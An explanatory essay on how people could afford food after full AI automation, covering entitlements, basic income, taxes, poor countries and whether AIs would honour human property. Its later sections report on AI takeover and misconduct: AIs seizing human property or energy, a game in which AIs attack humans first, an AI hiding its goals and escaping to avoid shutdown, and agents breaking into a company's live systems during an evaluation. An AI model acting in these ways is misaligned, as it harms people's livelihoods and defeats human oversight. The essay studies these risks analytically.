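Data centres can make electricity cheaper for other customers. *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2026) reports on a study by EPRI, an electricity research institute, which found that data centres slightly lowered average US retail prices between 2015 and 2024. A likely reason is that large new customers help pay for power lines that the grid needs anyway. The finding is compatible with the wholesale estimates because wholesale power makes up only about half of a retail bill,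 and because the study period ended before much of the recent construction.

Competition from AI for land and energy is not close to threatening anyone's subsistence in the United States. *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, 2026) estimates that higher electricity prices from data centres will add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to US inflation in 2030. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, that is $20 to $65. People in poor countries have much less room for higher prices, but going without a $200 phone is still a different kind of loss from going without a meal. A lasting rise in the price of farmland, fertiliser or grain that economists could trace to AI would be much more worrying, especially if higher prices did not lead to new supply.

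## Living on property and transfers instead of wages

People who can no longer live on wages need some other way to get food, however much of it the world produces. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen used "entitlement" to mean the set of goods a person can obtain through work, ownership, trade or legal right. A farmer can eat what she grows, a labourer can buy food with his wages, and a pensioner can claim money from the state. People starve when their entitlements no longer include enough food. Sen said in a lecture to the FAO that this can happen even when there is food in their own district, because what people can buy depends on what they have to sell.

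The Bengal famine of 1943 is Sen's best-known counterexample to the idea that famine comes from having too little food for too many people. Joshi (1981), reviewing Sen's book, wrote that most of us are Malthusians at heart and so picture famine this way. The economist Osmani puts the death toll at two to three million, in a province of about 60 million people. Sen calculated that Bengal had at least 9 percent more food per person in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. According to *Professor Sen's version*, a critic's summary of his account, he blamed wartime inflation, during which some groups earned more and ate more, leaving too little for everyone else.

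Other evidence suggests that Bengal really was short of food. Ó Gráda (2010) notes in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* that even a normal rice crop of 9 million tons gave a grown man less than 2,000 kilocalories a day. In February 1943 a provincial minister estimated the new crop at 6.9 million tons, against a need of 9.3 million. The authorities blamed hoarders, but officials searching for large private stocks found only about 100,000 tons, enough to feed the province for four days. The war cabinet in London offered at most 150,000 tons of wheat and barley, about 6 percent of the estimated gap.

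If the crop was a quarter too small, some people were bound to go hungry unless more food arrived. Entitlements still help explain who did. The government gave priority to Calcutta, where up to a million people worked in war industries. To keep boats from the Japanese, it also seized and destroyed those that could carry ten or more people, which left many fishermen and boatmen without a living.

A worker who has lost a job to a machine is in much the same position as those boatmen. The dispute about the 1943 harvest matters less here, because an automated economy could produce far more food than people need. People whose wages no longer buy enough food have to rely on what they own or on a legal right to support.

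### How little property would be enough

A fairly small amount of property could replace a subsistence wage. Suppose subsistence costs c dollars a year and gets more expensive at a rate g, while capital earns a return r. A person can then live indefinitely on a holding worth

c / (r − g).

If c = $1,000, which is close to the World Bank's extreme-poverty line, r = 10 percent, and g = 5 percent, the holding is $1,000 / 0.05, or $20,000. In the first year it earns $2,000. The owner spends $1,000 on subsistence and reinvests the rest, so the holding grows 5 percent, to $21,000, exactly enough to keep up with the rising cost of food and shelter.

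The formula is very sensitive to the gap between r and g.

| Yearly rise in the cost of subsistence | Holding needed if capital returns 10 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | $10,000 |
| 5 percent | $20,000 |
| 8 percent | $50,000 |
| 9 percent | $100,000 |
| 9.9 percent | $1,000,000 |
| 10 percent or more | No amount is enough |

A holding of $20,000 lasts 22 years if g equals r, and about 18 if g is 12 percent. Competition from machines for land and energy could raise g even while most other goods got cheaper. People could protect themselves by owning the scarce resources directly. A family with its own field doesn't pay the rising rent, and a shareholder in a company that owns farmland receives some of it.

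Steady returns are another generous assumption. If the $20,000 loses half its value in the first year and then earns 10 percent again, it runs out 12 years later. Today someone who loses their savings can usually go back to work, but after full automation they might never recover. Anyone living on capital would therefore need a good deal more than the minimum, or some kind of insurance.

For people who own nothing, the return doesn't matter at all, since even 100 percent of zero is zero.

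### Who has that much today

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2022, 42 percent owned no stock. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that American households hold, while the poorer half own 1 percent.

Most people own less than that. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 percent of all wealth, an average of about $4,100 each after adjusting for local prices. In the example above, that would pay for about five years of subsistence. If automation raised returns to 30 percent while g stayed at 5, the same $4,100 would be just enough to live on forever. But many people in that half own close to nothing, and much of what the others own is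 houses, land and animals rather than shares in fast-growing companies.

An owner who has paid off a house needs less income to stay alive, because the house already provides shelter. Trammell and Patel make a fair point about getting rich when they call a cheap house one of the worst assets to hold during automation, since it plays no part in producing computers, robots or energy.

Wealth figures also leave out state pensions, which many retired people depend on more than on savings. Retired people are legally entitled to these pensions, but governments usually pay for them by taxing wages, and full automation would shrink that revenue.

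### Who would own an automated economy

Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In their view, investment in machines raised wages and lowered returns, which kept inequality in check. After full automation, extra machines no longer need extra workers, so this correction stops. Unless governments redistribute wealth, almost everything then goes to people who start rich, save nearly all their income and take the right amount of risk, or to their heirs.

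They also expect small investors to earn less than large ones. Private companies, which ordinary savers can't easily invest in, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Even a modest disadvantage would be serious for someone who lives on the minimum. If small investors earn 7 percent instead of 10, and g is 5 percent, the holding that person needs rises from $20,000 to $50,000.

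Inequality can grow without more people going hungry. In the example, the $20,000 that one person lives on grows by 5 percent a year, while the fortune of a billionaire who spends almost nothing grows by 10 percent. After 50 years the ratio between them is ten times as large, but the poorer person can still buy the same food. The poor go hungry only if demand from the rich, or from the machines they own, raises the price of necessities, or if poor people lose what they have. To guard against the second danger, Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to limit how fast people can spend their assets.

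The essay drew several replies. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. For that to happen, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep earning enough to attract new investment no matter how much of it exists. AI hardware goes out of date quickly and could lose 30 percent of its value a year. If savers also want a 3 percent return, capital must earn at least 33 percent a year forever to keep attracting investment. This is a good reason to expect a long period in which wages still matter, but it is less reassuring about subsistence, because labour could keep a tenth of all income while many workers earned too little to buy enough food.

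Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* asks why it should matter who owns the robots if they already meet every material need. It could matter because robots that can feed everyone will not necessarily do so, and people need a claim to the food, as Sen argued. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies to another optimist, who preferred open markets to redistribution, that prices could fall and quality could rise while people without capital still starved. Mowshowitz doubts that humans would keep their property for long among much more capable AIs. If they did, he thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone comfortable.

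Paying each of the world's 8.2 billion people $1,000 a year for subsistence would take $8.2 trillion, about 7 percent of today's world output of roughly $120 trillion. If output grew tenfold and subsistence cost the same, the share would fall to 0.7 percent.

### Giving people an income or a share

A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum of cash without conditions. Governments have tested it in many pilot schemes, but no country has adopted it permanently, according to Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They point out that a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, so a government would have to tie it to something that also grows, such as total capital income. To cover subsistence, the payment has to keep up with the prices of food, energy and housing.

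Under universal basic capital, each person receives shares in companies instead of cash and lives on the dividends. The payments then grow with the economy, and no parliament has to vote for them each year. But people must not be able to sell their shares, or many would soon have nothing again. It would also take $164 trillion to give everyone alive $20,000 of capital, which is very roughly a third of what the world's households now own. If returns after full automation were 50 percent and growth were still 5 percent, about $2,200 each would be enough, for a total of $18 trillion.

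Governments could also hold the shares. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood recommend considering sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) as a form of insurance. A fund's AI shares are likely to pay well if AI replaces most workers, which is when people would need the money. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. The fund has to buy the shares beforehand, while they are still affordable. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits. Because these promises are voluntary, they are a weak basis for people's subsistence.

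Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, suspects that a large, permanent basic income would do little to help societies cope with mass unemployment. He would rather have the government top up pay for work that people find meaningful but that earns little or nothing today. That might be better for people's sense of purpose, but it would not protect everyone from hunger, since those too old, too young or too ill to work would still need an unconditional payment.

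### What governments could tax while humans are the main consumers

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, labour loses its importance but humans still consume most of what the economy produces. The difficulty is that governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. If α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's hours of work respond to take-home pay, the most a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, is

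(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

With ε = 0.5 and capital receiving a third of income, wage taxes can raise at most half of all output. That maximum falls to 9.5 percent if capital receives 90 percent of income, and to 1 percent if it receives 99 percent. Wage taxes might still raise a lot if output had grown enormously, but they would not apply to most of the new income.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace taxes on wages mainly with taxes on consumption. A consumption tax reaches people who live on wealth as well as people who live on wages, and it doesn't discourage saving. With a sales tax of 25 percent, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. If the money is first invested for a year at 10 percent, it grows to $110 and buys $88 worth, which is still 10 percent more. A tax that took half the investment return would cut that gain to 5 percent. A consumption tax raises the price of food for the poor, so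 it helps them only if the government pays out enough of the revenue in equal amounts. At 25 percent, someone who buys $1,000 worth of goods pays $250 in tax, so a $1,000 payment from the government leaves them $750 better off.

Albrecht's objection to taxing capital is strongest in this stage, while people still need wages. If savers insist on 5 percent after tax and the government takes half of all returns, companies have to earn 10 percent on each investment. They therefore invest less, workers have fewer tools, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less. Once nobody lives on wages, the tax can't hurt people by lowering them, so its main drawback would be slower growth.

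Taxes on rent avoid both problems, because a landowner can't move a field abroad and taxing the field doesn't make it smaller. Besides land, Korinek and Lockwood mention radio frequencies, satellite orbits and deposits of rare earths. Trammell and Patel object that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, which limits what such a tax could do about inequality. It could do much more about hunger, since 5 percent of today's output is $6 trillion, or about $730 per person. If output tripled and the share stayed the same, that would rise to $2,200 per person.

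Another advantage of funding a basic income from rent is that the income would rise when competition from machines made food more expensive. An income funded by a tax on computer sales, for example, would not be linked to food prices in this way.

### Harvesting from AIs

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AIs produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it themselves, for example to build more machines. Taxing what humans buy would then miss most of the economy. The government would have to tax the AIs' capital itself, deciding each year how much to take and how much to leave to grow.

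Their simplest model has one AI that owns all the capital. Each year the AI produces, spends part of the result on its own goals, and is left with some amount of capital. The government takes a share τ of that amount for people to consume, and the AI reinvests the rest. A higher τ gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. The best rate for the human population turns out to be

τ = 1 − β,

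where β is the value people place on consumption a year from now compared with consumption today. With β = 0.96, a common estimate, the rate is 4 percent. It doesn't depend on how productive the AI is or how much it spends on itself.

Suppose the AI starts with 1,000 units of capital and has 1,200 after a year's production and its own spending. A 4 percent tax gives people 48 units and leaves 1,152, so both the capital and people's consumption grow by about 15 percent a year. A 20 percent tax gives people 240 units at first but leaves only 960, and the economy shrinks from then on.

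The 4 percent figure depends on an assumption about how willing people are to put off consumption. If they are less willing, fast growth is a reason to take more at the start, because people will be much richer later anyway. With standard numbers and the growth in this example, Korinek and Lockwood get about 11 percent. That rate gives people 132 units in the first year instead of 48, and the 4 percent rate doesn't give them a larger yearly amount until the fifteenth year.

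Neither rate guarantees subsistence, because the model doesn't include a minimum that people need to stay alive. In the example, a 4 percent tax raises $8.2 trillion only if the AI starts with about $170 trillion of capital. With less than that, the government would have to charge a higher rate at first, even if that slowed growth.

Weinzierl asks a more basic question, which is why AIs would allow anyone to tax them if humans were no longer in charge. If humans still control the AIs, he sees little problem with taxing capital, since most countries already do so and it helps people accept the economic system as legitimate. Korinek and Lockwood's formula can be used to calculate how much a government should take, but it doesn't address how to collect the tax from a more powerful taxpayer.

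### Comparing the policies

In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues compared most of these proposals in a single framework. They treat production as combining physical capital, including computers and robots, with thinking, which humans or AI software can do. Developers can copy software onto any suitable machine almost at once, but someone has to build the machine. So once AI can do all the essential thinking, hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners eventually receive nearly all income. The table shows the effects they expect after full automation, assuming the government pays out any revenue as a basic income.

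| Policy | Ownership of capital | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower |
| Tax on capital, computers or robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build computers or robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Probably somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Probably somewhat lower |
| Tax on the output of AI software | Unchanged | No lasting effect |

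The last row covers "token taxes", which are taxes on each piece of text or other output an AI model generates. They could raise useful sums at first, while AI companies earn high profits. Growiec and colleagues expect the revenue to shrink as a share of the economy as software becomes abundant.

Ranking these policies by hunger instead of inequality could give a quite different order. Growiec and colleagues note that giving everyone the same sum doesn't change the spread of incomes, apart from the effect of the taxes that pay for it. If one person has nothing and another has $10,000, a payment of $1,000 to each leaves them $10,000 apart but lets the first person eat. Any tax that reliably raises a few percent of output, including those near the bottom of the table, could prevent starvation. Universal basic capital has a different advantage for subsistence, because a government may find it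 harder to take away property than to cancel a payment.

### Countries without an AI industry

All these policies work best where the government has jurisdiction over the owners of the machines. A country with no AI industry may have millions of people without wages and hardly anything to tax. Growiec and colleagues' framework shows that measures of inequality can be badly misleading in this case. If foreigners own the capital, the highest incomes go abroad, so the people who remain may look more equal while the country as a whole gets poorer. The effect on the local population is the same whether the income goes to foreign shareholders or to AIs that own themselves.

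Poor countries have grown over recent decades largely by combining imported equipment with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of growth to end once machines no longer need workers, because low wages will no longer give investors a reason to build factories there. Each country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital its people owned at the start. Countries with valuable resources have better prospects, as the data centres that American companies are building in the Gulf states suggest. Elsewhere, resource income is small. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, resource rents at the world average of 5 percent come to $50 per person. Foreign companies may own a large part of that, as in South Africa, where their share is about half.

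Taxing foreign capital is also difficult for a single country, because investors can put new money elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, it takes around a decade for the second country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. If capital earns 100 percent, it takes less than a year. A government could instead tax AI companies on what they sell to its residents, wherever the machines are, but this would raise little if residents had no incomes to spend.

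Many of the poorest people have some protection that city workers in richer countries lack. More than half of workers in low-income countries farm, often on their family's own land, and they can keep eating what they grow after the market value of their labour collapses. But they would have less cash for fertiliser and medicine if automated farms undersold them, and they could lose their protection if they sold the land or someone with better lawyers took it. Landless labourers and city dwellers in poor countries would be in the greatest danger, because they have neither land to farm nor a government that can afford to support them.

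That leaves money from abroad. Nearly 4 billion people live in countries that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, and giving each of them $1,000 a year would cost almost $4 trillion a year. Rich countries gave about $200 billion in aid in 2024. If their economies grew tenfold and they gave the same share of their income, aid would reach $2 trillion, about half of what is needed. To cover the rest, they would have to give about 0.6 percent of their income instead of 0.3, which is still less than the 0.7 percent that the United Nations has asked for since 1970 and that very few of them have ever given.

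Sen thought famines were unlikely in democracies, because newspapers report hunger and voters punish leaders who ignore it. Ó Gráda cites supporting research from India, which found that state governments gave more disaster relief where more people read newspapers and elections were more competitive. The same pressure might well secure a basic income for voters in the United States or China's richer democratic neighbours. It would do much less for people in a country that depends on foreign taxpayers, since they can't vote in the elections that decide how much they receive. Bengal was in that position in 1943. It had newspapers and an elected assembly, but a cabinet in London controlled the ships that could have brought grain and decided to use them for the war.

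## Whether AIs would honour human claims

People can live on dividends, rent or a basic income only while someone enforces their claims to that income. Today human judges, police and officials do that. If AIs took over those jobs along with all the others, people's food would depend on whether AIs had a reason to keep enforcing the claims. If AIs stopped and seized everything, humans would lose their income through a takeover rather than through the market.

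An AI that cared slightly about humans might honour their claims for that reason alone. Several writers think self-interest would be enough without such care.

### Why AIs might keep to the law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares our future among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want low prices, people they like and safety from theft. Hanson thinks humans could live well among robots with strange values if the robots applied the same law to humans as to one another. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that if people save modestly now and property rights stay secure, many of our descendants could survive among much richer neighbours, though those neighbours might outbid them for scarce things like sea views.

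This leaves open why strong robots would keep protecting weak humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes a mechanism that could work without kindness. Law commits a very large group to siding with the victim whenever a strong party attacks a weak one. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must win over most of the group, weighted by power, before somebody reports the plot, and every recruit risks punishment just for listening. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so many of the robbers should expect to be among the next victims.

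The less an AI would gain by seizing human property, the smaller the risk needed to deter it. If humans owned only a millionth of all wealth, an AI that cared only about its expected wealth would do better to leave them alone if seizing their property raised its chance of later losing everything to other AIs by more than one in a million. On this argument, people become safer as their share of wealth shrinks.

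*The case for AI property rights* applies similar reasoning to Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and easily win a civil war. Each of the other Americans would get about $3,000 if they divided the proceeds equally, but everyone would then worry about being next and stop investing.

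That fear is probably only a small part of what protects Alaskans. They have friends and relatives in every other state, and most Americans would think it wrong to rob them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes that empathy would explain why nobody robs left-handed people as well as law would, so their safety is poor evidence for the power of law.

Pensions are a better example of claims that are still honoured when the people who hold them are no longer useful. Until her death in 2020, Irene Triplett received $73.13 a month from the US government because her father had fought in the Civil War. She could offer the government nothing in return, and it would have saved money by stopping. But retired people in general have votes, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old too. AIs would not share the workers' reason for honouring these claims, because they don't expect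 to become human.

### Trade instead of conflict

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AIs legal rights. He argues that an AI that fears being shut down has a reason to hide its goals and try to escape, but that with legal rights it could pursue those goals openly and bargain for what it wanted.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models this idea as a game. Under today's law, companies own their AIs and can switch them off, so each side has to decide whether to attack the other first. The numbers in the table are only illustrative.

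| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. A treaty would not help, since nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. The two sides could then make many small deals that courts could enforce. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals both have earned more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring.

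This count leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but it also limits the value of even an endless series of deals. If each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, the series is worth 3/d, which exceeds the 5,000 from a surprise attack only if d is below 0.06 percent. A risk that trade will end has the same effect. If an AI thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance after every deal that people will have nothing left to sell, the series is worth 3,000, less than the attack.

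Rights make peace possible in this game, but distrust could still prevent it, because both sides have to expect peace. Even if trade were worth 6,000 to an AI, the AI would get nothing if humans attacked while it was trading. By these payoffs, it should attack if it thinks the chance of a human attack is above 50 percent.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the protection fails if human labour loses its value. They hope comparative advantage will preserve some of that value, which could happen if computer chips are what limits AIs. An AI might then pay people to maintain its machines, because people don't run on chips and it can easily spare the food and energy they need. If energy is the limit, every human worker uses energy the AI could put to better use, and Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

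Trade could therefore protect people while a shortage of chip factories limits AIs, but it would protect them much less once land and energy are the limits, which is when people would most need protection. Giving AIs property also removes Korinek's first exception, under which people collect all the rent because AIs own nothing. An AI with money has something to lose if it breaks the law, but it can also bid for farmland. Salib and Goldstein would still deny AIs a right to reproduce, because AIs could quickly copy themselves until they outnumbered humans many times over.

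### A law that leaves humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. Two AIs can agree on what each of them owns without including humans in the agreement. They point out that people have elaborate property laws but never applied them to dodos, and until fairly recently often didn't apply them to humans from other cultures.

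Georgia took the Cherokee's land while property law continued to work for its white citizens. In 1832 the state divided Cherokee territory into lots and gave them to white citizens in a lottery. The US Supreme Court ruled the same year that Georgia's laws had no force there, but the state carried on, and in 1838 the army drove out most of the remaining Cherokee. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died. Lottery winners could sell their lots or defend them in court, and had little reason to fear that their own land would be taken next.

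*Might law save us from uncaring AI* anticipates this problem. When a society has one obvious dividing line, a majority can form without much plotting because everyone can guess which side the others will take. Robbing the minority also sets less of a precedent for robbing others if no other group stands out as clearly. The line between humans and AIs is very clear, so the essay suggests blurring it through many kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures, trade and friendship across the line, and above all the same laws on both sides.

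Seizing one group's assets can still frighten people outside that group. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. People who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not get it back, even if they were not suspected themselves, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants at all.

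Human property might therefore be safest where powerful AIs would lose if it were seized. An AI-run bank that has lent money to a human landlord benefits if the landlord's title stays valid, at least when the bank would not get the land anyway. An AI-run company that rents land from the same person would gain if the title disappeared. Shares in AI companies look worryingly like the rented land, since a company that cancelled its human shareholders' claims could keep the dividends.

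AIs may also be better than people at forming a coalition. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses programs that can read one another's source code before deciding what to do. Such programs can cooperate even in a single encounter where people would have good reason to betray each other. An AI that could check that its partners would never turn on it would no longer need to fear that disregarding human claims would set a precedent for disregarding its own. The same ability could help AIs make a believable promise to protect humans, but only if they wanted to. For now, inspecting a modern AI reveals little about what it will do, which limits this ability.

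Experience with AI agents so far gives little reason to assume they will respect other people's property by default. Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that about 700 agents took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI.

### When governments no longer need their citizens

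People could also lose their claims without any AI breaking the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments look after people partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that treats its people badly enough risks an economy that stops working, or soldiers who refuse to shoot. If AIs produce the wealth, run the offices and operate the weapons, neglecting people no longer carries these risks.

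Kulveit and colleagues expect elections, if they continue, to matter less as AIs draft the laws, advise the politicians who vote on them and carry them out. They doubt that redistribution alone would solve the problem, because a basic income would make people depend on the state instead of employers just as the state stopped depending on people. In their worst case, people cannot meet basic needs in an apparently rich economy. AIs outbid them for land and energy, or companies stop maintaining supply chains for the goods humans use because so few customers can pay.

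Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil gains little from educating its people or keeping them healthy, because it needs only enough workers to extract and ship the oil. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it won't run out and could eventually replace those workers too.

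Resource-rich countries have treated their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa, and most people remained very poor.

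The political scientists Eibl and Hertog suggest that Oman's rulers shared the money because they had reason to fear a revolt. An armed rebellion in the south lasted until the mid-1970s. Drago and Laine think this kind of pressure would be much weaker against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. Oman is therefore an encouraging example of sharing, but its rulers' reason for sharing might not apply under full automation.

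Norway has shared its oil wealth even though its government had no rebellion to fear. Its state fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest bureaucracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already strongly democratic did not. This is fairly good news for people in established democracies, provided that they set up a way of sharing AI income before they lose their economic importance. In a country like Equatorial Guinea, AI could give the ruler another source of money that doesn't depend on the population.

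Even a well-governed state can pay its residents less than they expect. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half because the state was short of money, even though adult citizens could vote.

The comparison with oil states probably understates what voters can obtain without working. Rich countries spend around 8 percent of their output on public pensions, slightly more than the share of world output that would cover subsistence for everyone alive. Most of the money goes to people who have stopped working and pay less tax than they used to. Governments provide it because pensioners vote and younger voters want the same treatment later. After full automation, almost every voter would be in the pensioners' position, so a large majority would favour continuing the payments.

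How much that majority could achieve would depend on whether votes still decided what governments did. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest on this point, because people have usually defended their votes with strikes, protests and the loyalty of ordinary soldiers, all of which automation weakens. How soon this would happen is less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. During a slow transition, the government would still need many of its citizens, who could use their remaining leverage to secure an income or slow automation.

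### Whether dependence would make AIs helpful

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat humans kindly because they would depend on us. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao published a model of when this would be true. The model is based on natural selection rather than the AIs' motives, so AIs become common if their behaviour leads to more copies of them.

Each AI in the model can either spend everything it earns on making copies or spend a fraction c of it on a service for humans. A helpful AI makes fewer copies than its competitors, which benefit just as much from a thriving human population. But AIs of the same family share software and hardware, so one failure can hit them all. If humans prefer to restart the AIs that helped them, helping makes a family more likely to recover. A family that never helps grows quickly until the first shared failure, while one that always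 helps may grow too slowly, so selection often favours a mixture of helping and not helping.

If humans can perfectly tell which AIs have helped, and reward them only by restarting them, the share of helpful activity that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p) · (h_A/h_H),

or zero if the result is negative and one if it is above one. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation of AIs, h_A is the AIs' ability to restart themselves, and h_H is humans' ability to restart them. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, p is 2 percent and helping takes 10 percent of an AI's resources.

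| AIs' ability to restart themselves, compared with humans' | Helpful activity that selection favours |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 5% | 15.1% |
| 10% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 40% | None |

Helpfulness disappears once AIs can do about a fifth of what humans can do for them. AIs can reach that point by becoming more self-reliant or more numerous. If humans can do only a fixed amount of repair work, each doubling of the AI population halves the help available to each AI. Each of the last three rows is one doubling from the row above, so an AI population that grew eightfold could go from 15 percent helpful activity to none without better technology.

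Human mistakes further weaken AIs' incentive to help. With the same numbers, even AIs that cannot restart themselves have no reason to help unless people judge them correctly at least about 86 percent of the time. Checking AIs also takes effort, and people who don't do it still get much of the benefit, so checking may die out. This last problem seems less worrying than the others, because Lo and Zhao model it as natural selection among humans over generations, but a government could tax everyone and hire inspectors.

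Hadfield and Koh describe a related model by the economists Ely and Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Machines that copy themselves too readily spread in every stable outcome if nobody can perfectly distinguish them from ordinary ones. Eventually all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

Some help from AIs might not be enough to keep people alive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and selfish activity makes it shrink, and both effects get stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to people. Suppose helpful activity does twice as much good as an equal amount of selfish activity does harm. If the effect of AIs can grow without limit, at least a third of their activity has to be helpful for humans to survive. In the table's second row, selection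 favours only 15 percent helpful activity, so people would die out if the AIs could also keep outgrowing them without human help.

In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs that cannot restart themselves do not wipe people out, however selfish they are. As the human population shrinks, it can repair fewer AIs, and the next failures destroy so many of them that people can recover. Between these extremes, chance can determine the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 different sequences of failures from the same starting point, assuming that a larger human population could do more repairs and so encourage AIs to be more helpful. In 52 percent of the simulations, AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations to put people on a path of lasting growth.

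Governments could also punish unhelpful AIs by limiting how many copies they can make. In Lo and Zhao's example, this works if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of an AI's copies. A weaker penalty leaves selfish AIs with an advantage, while a stronger one favours AIs that only appear helpful, since inspectors sometimes punish helpful AIs by mistake. Even successful control might not last. If helping takes 5 percent of an AI's resources and brings no reward after the controls end, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to selfish ones falls to about 8 percent of its former level within 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

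The model contains no food, land or wages, and Lo and Zhao describe its thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it points to a weakness in Butler's idea, because AIs might depend on humans for a long time but not enough to gain from treating us well.

### Who owns the rest of the solar system

Even AIs that respected human property could take most of the solar system, because almost none of it belongs to anyone. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, space and celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation" by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use or occupation. The treaty also says that exploration and use should benefit all countries, but it doesn't require anyone to share profits. Countries must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and the owner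 of a spacecraft keeps it wherever it goes.

Several countries have decided that the ban covers the ground but not what a miner removes from it. A 2015 US law lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell the resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws that let companies own what they extract. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, state that extracting resources does not in itself count as national appropriation. They also provide for temporary "safety zones" around a site, where others are expected to coordinate with whoever is working there. About 60 countries had signed by the start of 2026, but China and Russia had not.

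Under these rules, an American company run entirely by AIs could mine an asteroid without owning it and keep everything it dug up. Its shareholders and any government that taxed it would benefit, but nobody else would have a claim. If the AIs owned themselves, there might be no human shareholders.

The Outer Space Treaty was written with flags and bases in mind, not machines that could dismantle Mercury. Digging up an entire planet and keeping all the material looks very much like appropriating the planet, but no court has had to decide how much extraction counts as appropriation.

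Owning land on Earth may not include a right to the sunlight that reaches it, so a farmer's fields could go dark while the title to them remained valid. In 1959 a Florida court allowed the Fontainebleau Hotel in Miami Beach to build a tower that shaded a neighbouring hotel's swimming pool, because the neighbour had no legal right to light that crossed someone else's land. Governments could still object to a swarm that shaded Earth, because the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to have due regard for one another's interests.

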